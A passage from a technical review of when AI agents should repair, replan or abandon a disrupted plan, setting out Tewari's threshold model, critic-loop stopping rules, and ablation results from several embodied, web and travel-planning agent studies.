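When the damage is real and waiting will not help, the agent must decide how much of its plan to change. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) compares three options. Repair changes only the damaged part of the plan, and includes most refine verdicts and small replans like MobiAgent's. Replanning discards the plan and makes a new one. Abandoning means giving up the goal or handing it to a person.

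The comparison depends on the depth of the damage, x, which is the share of the remaining plan that the agent has to re-examine. It runs from 0 (no damage) to 1 (the whole plan is affected). Tewari writes depth as *d*, but here d already stands for the disruption rate. The plan has n remaining actions, and s is the penalty for changing one of them, which Tewari calls the stability price. This penalty is positive when others rely on the plan. For example, a person may have approved it, or a second robot may be waiting in the bedroom for the mug.

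| Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Repair | V − quality loss(x) − repair cost(x) − s × n × share of actions that repair changes(x) |
| Replan | V − replanning cost − s × n × share of actions that replanning changes |
| Abandon | W |

V is the value of the best plan available after the disruption, and W is the value of the best alternative to the goal. Every term marked (x) grows with the depth of the damage, so the payoff from repair falls as damage deepens, while the payoff from replanning stays level. The two lines can cross only once, and repair is better below that threshold while replanning is better above it.

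Take a plan with n = 10. Let the repair cost be 6x, the quality loss 4x and the replanning cost 5. Repair changes 0.5x of the actions and replanning changes 0.8 of them. The total cost of repair is 6x + 4x + s × 10 × 0.5x = (10 + 5s)x, and the total cost of replanning is 5 + 8s. They are equal at

x = (5 + 8s)/(10 + 5s).

If s = 0, the threshold is 5/10, or 0.5. If s = 1, it is 13/15, or about 0.87.

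| Depth x | Repair and replanning costs if s = 0 | Better choice | Repair and replanning costs if s = 1 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 and 5 | repair | 4.5 and 13 | repair |
| 0.7 | 7 and 5 | replan | 10.5 and 13 | repair |
| 0.9 | 9 and 5 | replan | 13.5 and 13 | replan |

At a depth of 0.7, a new plan would be better and use fewer resources overall if nobody depended on the old one. When s = 1, however, the agent should still keep the patched plan. When s is 5/3 or higher, repair is at least as good as replanning at every depth.

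Abandoning the task is the best option only when repairing and replanning both yield less than W. Suppose V is 20 and W is 8. If s = 0, replanning yields 15, so it beats abandoning. If s = 1, replanning yields only 7, so the agent should never replan. Repairing yields 20 − 15x, which falls to 8 at x = 0.8, so the agent should repair up to that level of damage and abandon the task beyond it.

Tewari also considers what happens as the cost of planning falls. If replanning in this example has no cost and s = 0, the threshold falls to 0, and the agent should replan after every disturbance. With s = 1, the threshold stays at 8/15, or about 0.53. Designers who want agents to keep to an approved plan will therefore increasingly have to penalize departures from it, because the cost of planning will no longer discourage changes.

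The basic model assumes that a new plan always achieves V, the value of the best available plan. This overstates the value of replanning, because language models sometimes replace a mediocre plan with a worse one. An extension in Tewari's appendix lets either option fail, with failed repair leading to replanning and failed replanning to abandonment. In the example with s = 0, V = 20 and W = 8, a replanner that succeeds 80% of the time yields −5 + 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 8 = 12.6 instead of 15. The threshold then rises from 0.5 to 0.74 if repair always works, or to about 0.64 if repair also succeeds only 80% of the time. An unreliable planner is therefore a reason to repair more, even when nobody else depends on the plan.

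### How damage spreads through a plan

One broken action can affect many others. If the robot cannot find the mug, it cannot fill it, carry it or set it down. Tewari counts a broken action together with every later action that depends on it, directly or through others. If one action breaks at random, the average number affected is

1 + (number of dependent pairs)/n,

where a dependent pair is any two actions of which one relies, at whatever remove, on the other.

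In a serial plan of twelve actions, each action depends on all those before it, so a break at the first affects all twelve and a break at the last affects only that one. The plan has 12 × 11/2 = 66 dependent pairs, so a break affects 1 + 66/12 = 6.5 actions when averaged over the twelve positions. If the plan instead consists of three independent chains of four, each chain has 6 dependent pairs, and the average is 1 + 18/12 = 2.5.

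The shape of the plan can therefore determine whether repair or replanning is better. With the example's threshold of 0.5, a break in any of the first six actions of the serial plan affects more than half of the plan, so replanning is better. In the three chains, a single break can affect at most four of the twelve actions, so repair is always better. HoloMind's planner tries to keep dependencies between goals few, and this result gives a reason to do so in addition to the freedom to reorder goals.

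These counts are an upper limit on the real damage. If the cupboard holds a second mug, the robot can substitute it and leave the later steps unchanged. The formula is exact only for a single break. When several actions fail together, the affected parts may overlap, and then adding the averages overstates the total.

### Repeated disruptions

Over a long task, small problems accumulate, and revising the plan for each one may cost more than putting up with it. Tewari gives a two-period version that is easy to follow. Let an imperfect plan cost t in every period it remains in use, let a revision cost k, and let g be the chance of a new disruption before the second period. The agent should carry on as long as

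t ≤ k/(2 − g).

With k = 3 and no chance of a new disruption, the agent should tolerate a cost of up to 1.5 per period, because two periods at that level cost as much as one revision. If a new disruption is certain, it should tolerate up to 3, since the revised plan would soon be out of date too.

In the longer version, every repair also adds to what Tewari calls patch debt, the penalty for working from a plan full of earlier fixes. If the debt can eventually exceed the extra penalty for replanning, the agent should patch the plan for a while and then rebuild it. This would justify counting repairs since the last fresh plan. Unlike the retry counters in MobiAgent and Graph Harness, this count would include repairs that worked. But the debt is an assumption, and a repair that tidies the plan could reduce it.

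Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, a firm that invests in artificial intelligence, and discloses possible personal holdings whose value the paper's themes could affect. This potential conflict of interest matters most for the claim that the model describes real agents. Tewari ran no agents, fitted none of the costs to data, and based the claim on loose comparisons with earlier experiments, including a benchmark of travel-planning agents in which no single strategy was always best. The conflict matters little for the mathematics, because the proofs are short and readers can check them. The threshold result needs only the fact that a falling line crosses a level at most once.

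### When to stop repairing

A critic and a repairer can also work on a plan in a loop before the agent acts on it. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, ask when the loop should end if both of them make mistakes. Let b be the probability that the current plan is correct, α the chance that one repair fixes a wrong plan, and β the chance that one repair breaks a correct plan. Another round changes the probability of having a correct plan by

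(1 − b)·α − b·β.

This is positive only while b is below α/(α + β), so the loop should stop once b reaches that value. The rule has the same form as the recovery–disruption condition, with 1 − b in place of p, α in place of r and β in place of d, but b refers to one particular plan, and the system updates it after every check.

The critic judges each plan eight times, and Bayes' rule updates b from the number of approvals and the critic's rates of missed failures and false alarms. Two experimental settings, both using school mathematics problems, show how much the answer depends on the repairer. In one, the loop ran normally. In the other, the repairer received a corrupted copy of the problem while the critic saw the original, which made repairs unusually destructive.

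| | Normal loop | Corrupted repairs |
|---|---|---|
| α (repair fixes a wrong answer) | 0.423 | 0.320 |
| β (repair breaks a correct answer) | 0.020 | 0.786 |
| Stop when b reaches | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| b after five approvals out of eight on the first answer | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Decision | repair again | stop |

The two settings have the same votes and similar estimates of b, but lead to opposite decisions. A fixed rule, such as stopping when the critic's confidence reaches 80%, would be too lax in one setting and too strict in the other.

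With corrupted repairs, five compulsory rounds cut the share of correct answers from 70.0% to 11.6%. The stopping rule ended at 72.2%, not clearly better than the first answers, so almost all of its benefit came from avoiding damage. In the normal loop, the stopping rule reached 84.5% and five compulsory rounds reached 87.5%. Compulsory repair was unsafe even with a good critic. On MATH-500, a harder mathematics test, the critic missed about 11% of wrong answers and rejected about 12% of correct ones, but five rounds still lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 15.0% because the repairer made most of the correct answers it revised wrong.

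The stopping value, α/(α + β), is also the share of correct answers that endless repair approaches from any starting point, provided α and β stay constant. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derived this limit earlier and tested it by starting a model at accuracies between 0% and 100%, all of which converged to the same value. However, the rates do not always stay constant. If the first-round rates had held with corrupted repairs, accuracy would have settled at about 29%, but it had already fallen to 12.2% after three rounds. In the normal loop, the chance of fixing a wrong answer fell from about 42% in the first round to 3% in the fifth, presumably because the easy errors were fixed first. A designer who assumes first-round rates throughout will therefore expect too much from later repairs.

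The rule also fails when the critic's votes carry almost no information. With Llama-3-8B, the critic approved correct and incorrect answers at nearly the same rate. The system estimates the critic's error rates from the pattern of votes, without knowing the right answers, and it estimated a false-alarm rate of 8% when the true rate was 61%. It therefore treated rejections as strong evidence of error and kept repairing answers, and accuracy fell from 80.3% to 22.3%. For such cases, Wu and colleagues propose keeping the existing answer unless a new one receives at least five more approvals out of eight, which held accuracy at 79.3%. This fallback suits plans and code, where the system can keep an old version, but not robot actions that can't be undone, such as pouring coffee.

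### How far each model trusts the critic

The models differ most in what they assume about the critic's judgment.

| Model | Is the critic's diagnosis assumed to be correct? | Other main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery–disruption condition | No. Wrong diagnoses show up in r and d | r and d from the pilot apply to later tasks |
| Polat and colleagues' split | No. Missed failures and false alarms have their own terms | One correction per claim, with no chain of later effects |
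| Xiao and colleagues' rule | No, but it relies on predictions of success with and without help | New situations resemble those used to train the predictors |
| Tewari's threshold | Yes. The agent knows the depth of the damage or can pay to measure it exactly | Costs grow steadily with depth |
| Wu and colleagues' stopping rule | No. The critic's votes may be wrong at known rates | Votes are independent and the rates hold steady |

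Tewari's assumption is the most demanding, because a real critic often has to guess how deep the damage goes. The model can still be used to calculate what knowing the depth is worth. In the earlier example with s = 0 and V = 20, suppose the depth is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. Replanning yields 15 at either depth. Repair yields 17 at 0.3 and 13 at 0.7, which also averages 15. An agent that knows the depth can repair at 0.3 and replan at 0.7, for an average of 16, so an exact diagnosis is worth 1. If the possible depths were 0.7 and 0.9, replanning would be right either way and the diagnosis would be worth nothing. Tewari concludes that measuring the damage is useful only when the plausible depths lie on both sides of the threshold.

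A diagnosis is worth less when the critic is unreliable. If the critic mistakes shallow damage for deep, the agent replans and gets 15. If it mistakes deep damage for shallow, the agent repairs and gets 13. Wrong diagnoses therefore average 14, compared with 16 for correct ones. A critic that is right 75% of the time yields 0.75 × 16 + 0.25 × 14 = 15.5, so its diagnosis is worth half as much as an exact one. At 50% the diagnosis is worth nothing, and below that the agent would do better to ignore the critic and replan every time. If the computing and delay for each diagnosis reduce the payoff by 0.5, consulting the critic about depth is worthwhile only if it is right more than 75% of the time, even if it is good at detecting that something has gone wrong.

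## Experiments that remove the critic or its power to replan

The theory does not predict the size of a critic's effect, so it has to be measured. The easiest way is an ablation, in which researchers remove or disable one component, rerun the tasks and compare the results. If the rest of the agent still works normally, the difference in success rate is the critic's net effect, p·r − (1 − p)·d. An ablation compares only totals, so it cannot show which tasks succeeded because of the critic and which failed because of it. A bigger problem is that agents built around a critic often do not work normally without one.

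### HoloMind on the LongAct benchmark

Zhu and colleagues tested HoloMind on LongAct, their benchmark of 300 household tasks in more than 100 simulated homes. GPT-5 proposed objects and end states for each task, people wrote the instructions and the checklist, and a second team verified them. The simulator gives the agent exact depth and labelled object outlines, which makes perception easier than on a real robot.

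Besides goal completion and success rate, LongAct counts steps. Each 0.25 metres of movement or 30 degrees of rotation is one navigation step, and each interaction with an object is one manipulation step. LongAct also measures an improvement rate, which is positive when an agent's progress speeds up during a run. To calculate it, LongAct divides the curve of accumulated goal completion into equal segments, fits a straight line to each, and then fits another line through the resulting slopes. The improvement rate is the slope of that last line, averaged over several ways of dividing the run.

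In the ablation, every module used Qwen3-VL-32B, and each variant disabled one module. For comparison, a person steered the robot with a keyboard and mouse and could reread the instructions at any time.

| Agent | Goal completion | Success rate | Navigation steps | Manipulation steps | Improvement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 92.9% | 66.7% | 376 | 56.5 | 1.78 |
| HoloMind | 51.2% | 15.0% | 1,692 | 28.7 | 1.64 |
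| Without high-level planner | 32.6% | 12.2% | 1,435 | 24.5 | 0.60 |
| Without episodic memory | 51.3% | 17.7% | 2,221 | 36.3 | 1.11 |
| Without critic | 29.2% | 6.54% | 2,018 | 222 | 0.16 |

Even the person missed at least one condition in a third of the tasks, so the success rate is a strict measure.

Removing the critic hurt performance the most. Goal completion fell by 22 points, from 51.2 to 29.2, and manipulation steps rose almost eightfold, probably because the agent kept repeating interactions that had no effect. The improvement rate is proportional to the scores, so the lower goal completion alone would have reduced it from 1.64 to about 0.94 (1.64 × 29.2/51.2). The rest of the drop in the improvement rate must come from longer runs or from progress that no longer sped up.

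The success rates are much less certain than they look. Zhu and colleagues do not state how many tasks the ablation used, but the agents' success rates all match whole numbers of tasks out of 107. If so, HoloMind completed 16 tasks with the critic and 7 without it. If the critic made no difference, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Removing the episodic memory, which stores the run's history and lessons from past tasks, raised the success rate from 15.0% to 17.7%, or from 16 tasks to 19. The memory probably wasn't harmful, since the agent took more steps without it and goal completion did not change. The three-task difference is more plausibly noise. The fall in goal completion is stronger evidence that the critic matters, because goal completion is measured over every condition of every task.

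Removing the critic also stops its fixes from accumulating in the memory. But removing the whole memory left goal completion unchanged, so the loss of those fixes probably explains little of the 22-point fall.

Zhu and colleagues did not disable refine and replan separately, and did not report how often the critic raised false alarms. Their ablation therefore does not show which verdict matters most, or whether a critic that objected less often would do better.

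### Enlarging one module at a time

A second experiment keeps every module in place, so it avoids crippling the agent. Zhu and colleagues started with Qwen3-VL-8B in all modules and upgraded one module at a time to the 32B model.

| Module upgraded to 32B | Goal completion | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.5% | 2.80% |
| High-level planner | 26.3% | 2.80% |
| Executor | 27.1% | 4.67% |
| Critic | 28.5% | 6.54% |
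| Low-level planner | 42.8% | 7.47% |
| All | 51.2% | 15.0% |

The larger critic raised the number of successful tasks from 3 to 7 out of 107. The larger low-level planner completed 8, which is too close to 7 to show which upgrade was better. Goal completion shows a clear advantage for the larger planner, which added 18.3 points compared with 4.0 for the larger critic.

The low-level planner has to turn the critic's advice into new sub-goals. If it cannot write a workable sequence for finding and moving a mug, a better critic will mostly detect more failures that the planner cannot fix. For this agent, at least, a larger model would be more useful in the low-level planner than in the critic. This is consistent with the first ablation, which removed the critic entirely, because even a weak critic may be able to stop an agent from pressing the same switch 50 times.

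### MobiAgent with and without replanning

Liu and colleagues compared the full MobiAgent system with two variants on four tasks from BEHAVIOR-1K, a benchmark of simulated household activities, with ten trials per task. One variant kept the critic but ignored its replan signals, so the robot could only retry the current skill. The other had no critic. The robot had to turn on a radio, put three soda cans in the kitchen bin, stack two storage containers in the garage, or bring two bottles of beer from the refrigerator and close its door.

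| Successes out of ten | Radio | Cans | Containers | Beer | Total out of 40 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 26 (65%) | 50% to 78% |
| Replan signals ignored | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 16 (40%) | 26% to 55% |
| No critic | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 (10%) | 4% to 23% |

Each interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit the total reasonably well, assuming the 40 trials are independent. The difference between 26 and 4 is far too large to be chance. The difference between 26 and 16 is less secure, since a gap that size would appear by chance about 5% of the time. The intervals don't estimate success rates on other household tasks, and four tasks are a small sample.

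Replanning made no difference on the radio task, which normally takes only four sub-tasks, and added two to four successes on each of the other three tasks. With ten trials per task, the differences among those gains mean little.

Of the successful runs, 39% included at least one replan. Successful runs averaged 0.95 replans overall, so those with any replans averaged about 2.4 (0.95/0.39). This is close to the limit of three, and a higher limit might have saved some of the failed runs. If the 39% refers to the full system's 26 successes, it is about ten runs, which is also the number of successes lost when the robot ignored replan signals. This match suggests that replanning rescued those runs, but some of them might have succeeded without a new plan.

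Some of the replans may also have corrected the critic's own errors. Suppose the robot has put a can in the bin but the critic keeps returning "incomplete". In the full system, the retry limit eventually forces a replan, and the planner can detect that the can is in the bin and move on. With replan signals ignored, the robot stays stuck on the finished sub-task. Since this critic's false alarms outnumbered its missed failures, such cases could account for part of the 25-point gap, but Liu and colleagues did not count them.

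### Losing the signal that a step is finished

MobiAgent relies on the critic's "complete" verdict to move on, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that without the critic the system cannot reliably determine whether a skill has finished or failed. The 55-point drop therefore reflects the loss of both error correction and a basic control signal. A timer or a simple sensor might partly replace that signal.

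MobiAgent's main competitor was designed to work without a critic. It uses a separately trained model for each task, moves between stages without a critic's approval, and succeeded in 17 of the same 40 trials, about four times as many as MobiAgent with its critic removed. The two systems differ in many other ways, but the comparison suggests that MobiAgent's 10% is a poor estimate of what a robot can do without a critic.

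Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EmboEagle*, came closer to separating the completion signal from correction. Their robot arms rearrange blocks and other objects in tasks that require remembering an earlier scene. A supervising model, GPT-6 Astra, can let the executor continue, move it to the next stage, revise the plan, start a recovery after a failure, or assist before one occurs. Recovery and assistance both use ready-made movements, such as releasing an object or grasping it at a specified point. The ablation covered four tasks.

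| Variant | Mean success rate |
|---|---|
| Executor with no supervisor | 6.0% |
| Stage updates and assistance, but no recovery | 54.5% |
| Stage updates and recovery, but no assistance | 90.8% |
| Full system | 97.0% |

Removing the whole supervisor lowered performance by 91 points, while removing recovery alone lowered it by 42.5. Using the first figure as the value of error correction would therefore overstate it by a factor of two. The 42.5-point drop is still large and comes mostly from the loss of local repairs, since the variant without recovery could still revise its plan. That variant also lost the check that normally follows each repair, so the figure measures the combined effect of repair and re-checking.

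The executor in this system had learned to follow instructions for one stage at a time, which helps explain why it did so badly alone. AR-WAM, a competing model that Xu and colleagues classify as a control policy rather than an agent framework, averaged 67% on the same four tasks.

Xu and colleagues also varied how often the supervisor checked the work, using all nine tasks in the benchmark. Checking every 32 control steps gave a success rate of 93.7%, and checking every 64 steps gave 64.8%. They then trained a small network to predict, from the executor's internal activity, when the supervisor would do anything other than let the work continue. Calling the supervisor only when the network predicted this gave 91.3%, with about four calls per successful run instead of fifteen. Most of the calls were therefore unnecessary, but checking less often at fixed intervals lowered the success rate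 because the few important calls came too late.

### Whether there is anything to correct

Wei, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Study of Embodied System 2 over Full Task Execution*, removed a verifier and a recovery procedure together from an agent that could still function without them. The agent looks at the scene, chooses its next action and decides when the task is finished. The verifier compares images from before and after each movement or manipulation and returns success, failure or ambiguous. After a failure, the recovery procedure has the agent look again, approach again or retry.

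The tasks came from two household simulators, ProcTHOR and BEHAVIOR, and fell into four groups. Routine tasks specify what to do. Observation-dependent tasks require the agent to find out what needs doing, for example by checking which dishes are dirty. Failure-recovery tasks contain a fault, such as a grasp that the simulator forces to fail. Composite tasks combine several of these.

| Task group | ProcTHOR, with checks | ProcTHOR, without | BEHAVIOR, with checks | BEHAVIOR, without |
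|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 33.1% | 34.6% | 36.0% | 38.0% |
| Observation-dependent | 37.8% | 42.2% | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| Failure-recovery | 39.2% | 27.7% | 65.4% | 21.5% |
| Composite | 17.0% | 18.0% | 30.0% | 29.0% |
| All | 32.2% | 30.4% | 43.3% | 30.0% |

Converting the percentages to task counts shows that, across both simulators, removing the checks lost 72 of the 260 failure-recovery tasks and gained 8 of the other 610. The checks were very useful when something had gone wrong and had almost no effect otherwise. The gain of 8 tasks could easily be noise, so it is weak evidence that the checks disrupted sound work, but fairly good evidence that any disruption was rare.

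This fits the theory section's condition that a critic's benefit grows with the share of tasks the agent would fail alone. But the agent failed about two-thirds of routine tasks with or without these checks, so many of its failures had causes the checks could not address. A critic's benefit depends on the share of failures that come from faults it can detect and the agent can fix.

The overall figures also depend on the mix of tasks. Wei and colleagues chose to make about 30% of the tasks failure-recovery tasks. In their simulators, an ordinary manipulation moves the object directly, without simulating the grasp, so accidental slips do not occur. A real robot would have more accidents on routine tasks, so the checks would probably be more useful there.

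Retrying and replanning help most when the agent always notices a fault and knows how to fix it. *AEROS* (2026) created such a case by making a robot's alignment step fail half the time.

| Response to a failure | Successes in 100 trials | 95% interval | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49 | 39% to 59% | 3.5 |
| One retry | 79 | 70% to 86% | 4.3 |
| One retry, then reset the alignment and replan | 100 | 96% to 100% | 5.2 |

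With a 50% chance of success per attempt, at least one of two independent attempts would succeed 75% of the time (1 − 0.5²), which is close to the result with the retry. Every remaining run succeeded after escalation because the reset removed the cause of the failure. The experiment shows that the sequence of retry, reset and replan works as designed, but it did not test whether a model can recognise the fault.

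### Separating detection, advice and limits

In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the decision about whether to intervene but kept the interventions. Sentry monitors an agent that uses websites and apps. If an action has an invalid format, Sentry prompts the agent for a corrected one. If the agent is looping or its reasoning does not match its observations, Sentry gives it guidance based on earlier recoveries. The ablation used Qwen3.5-9B for both the agent and Sentry and averaged five runs on two benchmarks. WebShop, a simulated online shop, scores how well a purchase matches the request, and AppWorld counts how many checks an agent's work in simulated apps passes. Both give credit for partial work, so these figures are not success rates.

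| Variant | WebShop reward | AppWorld checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.170 | 25.6% |
| Full Sentry | 0.468 | 38.5% |
| No format correction | 0.297 | 31.2% |
| No guidance | 0.272 | 26.9% |
| No check that intervention is needed | 0.136 | 23.7% |

Without the check, Sentry gave advice indiscriminately, and the agent did worse on both benchmarks than it would have done alone. The same kind of advice had more than doubled the WebShop reward when Sentry gave it selectively. Among these ablations, this is the clearest evidence that false alarms can cancel out a critic's whole benefit. Removing a critic altogether is therefore a crude test, because the result depends heavily on how selective that critic was.

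Another limit of ablations is that the losses from removing each component need not add up to the total benefit, so they do not measure each component's share of it. On WebShop, Sentry raised the reward by 0.298. Removing format correction lowered it by 0.171 and removing guidance lowered it by 0.196, for a sum of 0.367. The two repairs evidently depend on each other, since an agent that never produces a valid action cannot benefit from good advice about which product to buy.

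An agent that can always request another check needs a firm limit on how often it does so, and this limit can matter as much as the checks themselves. The agent built by Wei and colleagues has a controller that restricts how often it can explore or retry. Removing this controller lowered the overall success rate by 11.8 points on ProcTHOR and 17.6 on BEHAVIOR, more than removing the verifier and recovery procedure did. On ProcTHOR, the agent without the controller succeeded on 20.4% of tasks, slightly below the 21.1% that the same model achieved with none of the added modules. It spent long stretches looking and confirming without touching anything.

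The most useful ablations of replanning keep some other form of criticism in place. *PreFlect* (2026) describes an agent that criticises its plan before acting, using a list of common planning errors, and can replan during execution. The test used the 165 validation questions of GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and other tools. The underlying agent answered 46.1% correctly and PreFlect answered 58.2%. Without replanning, PreFlect scored 51.5%, a loss of 11 questions. Without the list of planning errors, it scored 50.3%, a loss of 13. Criticism before and during execution contributed about equally, although differences of this size on 165 questions are uncertain.

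*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) tests the effect of replanning separately from the effect of feedback quality. Its planner turns a person's request into a formal task, and a program tries to build a controller for the equipment. If the program fails, the planner tries again using the program's report. The full system succeeded on 76.4% to 87.9% of tasks, depending on the language model. It did better than a version with simplified feedback for all three models tested, and the version that could not replan did worst. The benefit therefore came partly from having another attempt and partly from knowing why the last one failed.

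### Whether the same computation would have helped anyway

The version without replanning was also the fastest, because it made at most one planning attempt. In most of these ablations, the full agent makes more model calls and often gets more attempts, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation rather than from criticism.

*Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) reports that removing the verifier from a tool-using agent lowered its pass rate on the ToolBench benchmark from 75.1% to 47.6% and its full accuracy on the NESTFUL benchmark from 0.44 to 0.15. But without the verifier, the agent returned its first results directly to the user, whereas the full agent could replan and try again. Because the experiment compares one attempt with several, it cannot show how much the verifier's judgment added.

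Neither the HoloMind nor the MobiAgent ablation let the agent without a critic use the computation it saved, for example to run each task twice and keep the better result, or to run a larger model. In a rough comparison from HoloMind's results, the agent with 32B models and no critic met 29.2% of conditions, while the agent with 8B models and a critic met 24.5%. However, the agent without a critic needed seven times as many manipulation steps, and Zhu and colleagues do not report how much computation either agent used.

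Li, Paik and Sui (2026), in *LocalLSTC*, tested an agent that operates desktop programs. It records what each action achieved, responds to errors and loops, and checks the finished work when the planner signals a stop. They ran it with Qwen3.5-9B on the 369 tasks of OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer work, and reported how many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) each variant used.

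| Variant | Success rate | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent | 47.6% | 252,000 |
| No final check | 44.7% | 228,000 |
| No handling of loops and stalls | 45.1% | 285,000 |
| No feedback from execution at all | 41.5% | 247,000 |

The final check used about a tenth of the tokens and may have raised the success rate by 2.9 points. Handling loops appears to have saved more tokens than it used, since the agent used 13% more tokens without it. But Li and colleagues ran each ablated variant only once, and the full agent's success rate had a standard deviation of 3.4 points between runs when they limited it to 50 steps per task. The effects of removing these two parts are too small to distinguish from that variation.

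Removing all feedback from execution had a larger effect, lowering the success rate by 6.1 points. Of these ablations, it comes closest to a comparison at equal token use. Tokens fell by only 2%, so extra computation is unlikely to explain the difference. However, this variant also removed the record of progress that the planner relies on, so the 6.1-point drop reflects the loss of both that record and the evaluation of what had been done.

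## Experiments that compare local repair with full replanning

When Liu and colleagues removed replanning from MobiAgent, the robot could only retry, so their ablation does not show whether a modest repair of the old plan would have worked as well as a new one. Other experiments compare repair and replanning more directly. In some of them the agent is told what went wrong, while in others a model has to detect it. Detection is the hardest part of a critic's job, so results from the first group show what an agent could achieve with a nearly perfect critic.

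### Plan stability in classical planning

When the world no longer matches its plan, or the goals change, a planner can plan again from scratch or adapt the old plan. In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) compared these two options on stability, meaning how closely the new plan resembles the old one.

A simple measure of the difference between two plans is the number of actions that appear in only one of them. Suppose a plan has twelve actions and a repair replaces one of them with a new action. The difference is two, because one action was removed and one was added. A new twelve-action plan that keeps only seven of the original actions has a difference of ten.

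Stability matters most when people depend on the plan, which is the situation that Tewari's stability price represents.

Fox and colleagues built their repair method on LPG, an existing planning program. In experiments, it produced plans that were closer to the originals than those from replanning, and it could also produce them more efficiently. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) describes the new plans as coming faster and with fewer revisions. These advantages are not guaranteed, because adapting a plan can take as long as making a new one in the worst case, and the method may not find the closest workable plan. The planner also received the changed situation as input, so it did not have to detect the change.

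Counting actions gives every change equal weight. Some planning researchers have argued that an agent should protect its commitments instead. For example, swapping two museums on a free afternoon costs nothing, but cancelling a hotel may mean losing the deposit.

### Repairing a disrupted trip

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*, counted commitments. Each of their test cases starts with a travel itinerary that the customer has accepted. Then a flight, hotel or attraction becomes unavailable, and the agent must produce a complete new itinerary that still meets the original request, including its budget and timing. They compared three strategies:

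- *Full replanning.* A language model reads the request and extracts the requirements. Z3, a program that finds solutions to sets of logical constraints, then builds a new itinerary without trying to keep the old bookings.
- *Hierarchical repair.* A program called IPyHOPPER arranges the old itinerary as a tree of tasks and sub-tasks. It finds the action that no longer works and replaces the smallest part of the tree containing it. If that fails, it moves up and replaces a larger part. It uses no language model.
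- *Local editing.* A language model adds, replaces or deletes individual items and leaves everything else alone. It gets two rounds to fix one disruption and one extra round for each further disruption.

The first test had 500 cases with one disruption each. A valid repair existed in 375 of them. In the other 125, the customer had insisted on a hotel that was no longer available, so the right response was to report that the request could not be met. The second test had 200 repairable cases in which two or three bookings failed at once.

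| Strategy | Language model | Valid repairs, one disruption | Correct refusals | Valid repairs, several disruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.0% | 100% | 93.0% |
| Full replanning | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.1% | 68.0% | 85.5% |
| Full replanning | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 88.5% | 98.4% | 84.0% |
| Hierarchical repair | none | 95.7% | 100% | 89.0% |
| Local editing | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 83.7% | 100% | 67.0% |
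| Local editing | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84.8% | 100% | 75.5% |
| Local editing | Qwen 3.8 Flash | 73.3% | 48.0% | 67.0% |

With one disruption, hierarchical repair and the best version of full replanning differed by a single case. With several disruptions, replanning succeeded on eight more cases out of 200. It succeeded on 19 cases where repair failed, and repair succeeded on 11 where replanning failed. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 20% of the time.

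The strategies differed much more in how much they changed the rest of the trip. Yuan and colleagues counted the changes in each successful repair and calculated the share of the original commitments that remained.

| Strategy | Changes, one disruption | Kept | Changes, several disruptions | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | 6.6 | 65% | 9.0 to 9.1 | 57% |
| Hierarchical repair | 1.0 | 93% | 2.2 | 87% |
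| Local editing | 1.0 | 92% to 93% | 2.1 to 2.2 | 86% to 87% |

This gap remains among the 346 single disruptions that both hierarchical repair and replanning with Gemini fixed, so it does not arise only because the strategies succeeded on different cases. On these disruptions, replanning made an average of 6.8 changes and repair made 1.0, so nearly six of the replanner's changes per disruption were unnecessary.

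By these figures, repair is the better choice even when the penalty for each change is small. Suppose a valid itinerary is worth 100 points, a failure is worth nothing, and each change subtracts s points. With several disruptions, replanning scores 93 − 8.4s on average and hierarchical repair scores 89 − 2.0s. Repair is better once s exceeds about 0.6, which is about $12 per changed booking on a trip worth $2,000 to the customer.

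#### Repair first, then replan

Most critics try a local repair first and replan only if it fails. Yuan and colleagues did not test this combination, but its results can be estimated from their counts. With several disruptions, hierarchical repair fixed 178 of 200 cases, and replanning with Gemini would have fixed 19 of the remaining 22, bringing the total to 197. The successful itineraries would have had about 2.8 changes on average, compared with 9.1 for replanning alone. With one disruption, the combination would have fixed 373 of the 375 repairable cases.

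This assumes that the agent can tell when the repair has failed. It could in 12 of the 22 failures, because the program hit its five-minute time limit. Detecting the other ten may have required a separate check of the finished itinerary.

The time limit could probably have been much shorter. Hierarchical repair took 20 seconds on average, but timeouts account for about 18 of those, so the 188 cases that didn't time out averaged about 2.4 seconds. Giving up after ten or twenty seconds would have lost few successes and sent the stuck cases to the replanner sooner. This is a good reason to set a firm limit on local repair, at least where successful repairs are quick.

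#### What the trial leaves open

Local editing did worse than the other two strategies when several bookings failed at once. With Gemini, it fixed 46 of 50 cases in which a flight and a hotel were unavailable, but only 19 of 50 in which an attraction was unavailable too. One fix can create another problem, as when a later flight makes the traveller miss a museum visit, and the editor has few rounds to detect this. The groups of cases used different itineraries, so some may have been harder.

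Local editing made far smaller changes than full replanning but used 17 to 24 times as many tokens for one disruption and 32 to 42 times as many for several. Refining a plan instead of replanning may therefore not save computation.

The strategies differ in search method, feedback and budget as well as in how much of the plan they change. Full replanning relied on a solver, and the language model only interpreted the request. A language model that rewrote the whole trip itself might make more mistakes. The solver also had no instruction to preserve bookings, so the extra changes came from ignoring the old plan rather than from starting a new search. A replanner told to stay close to the old itinerary would probably keep more of it.

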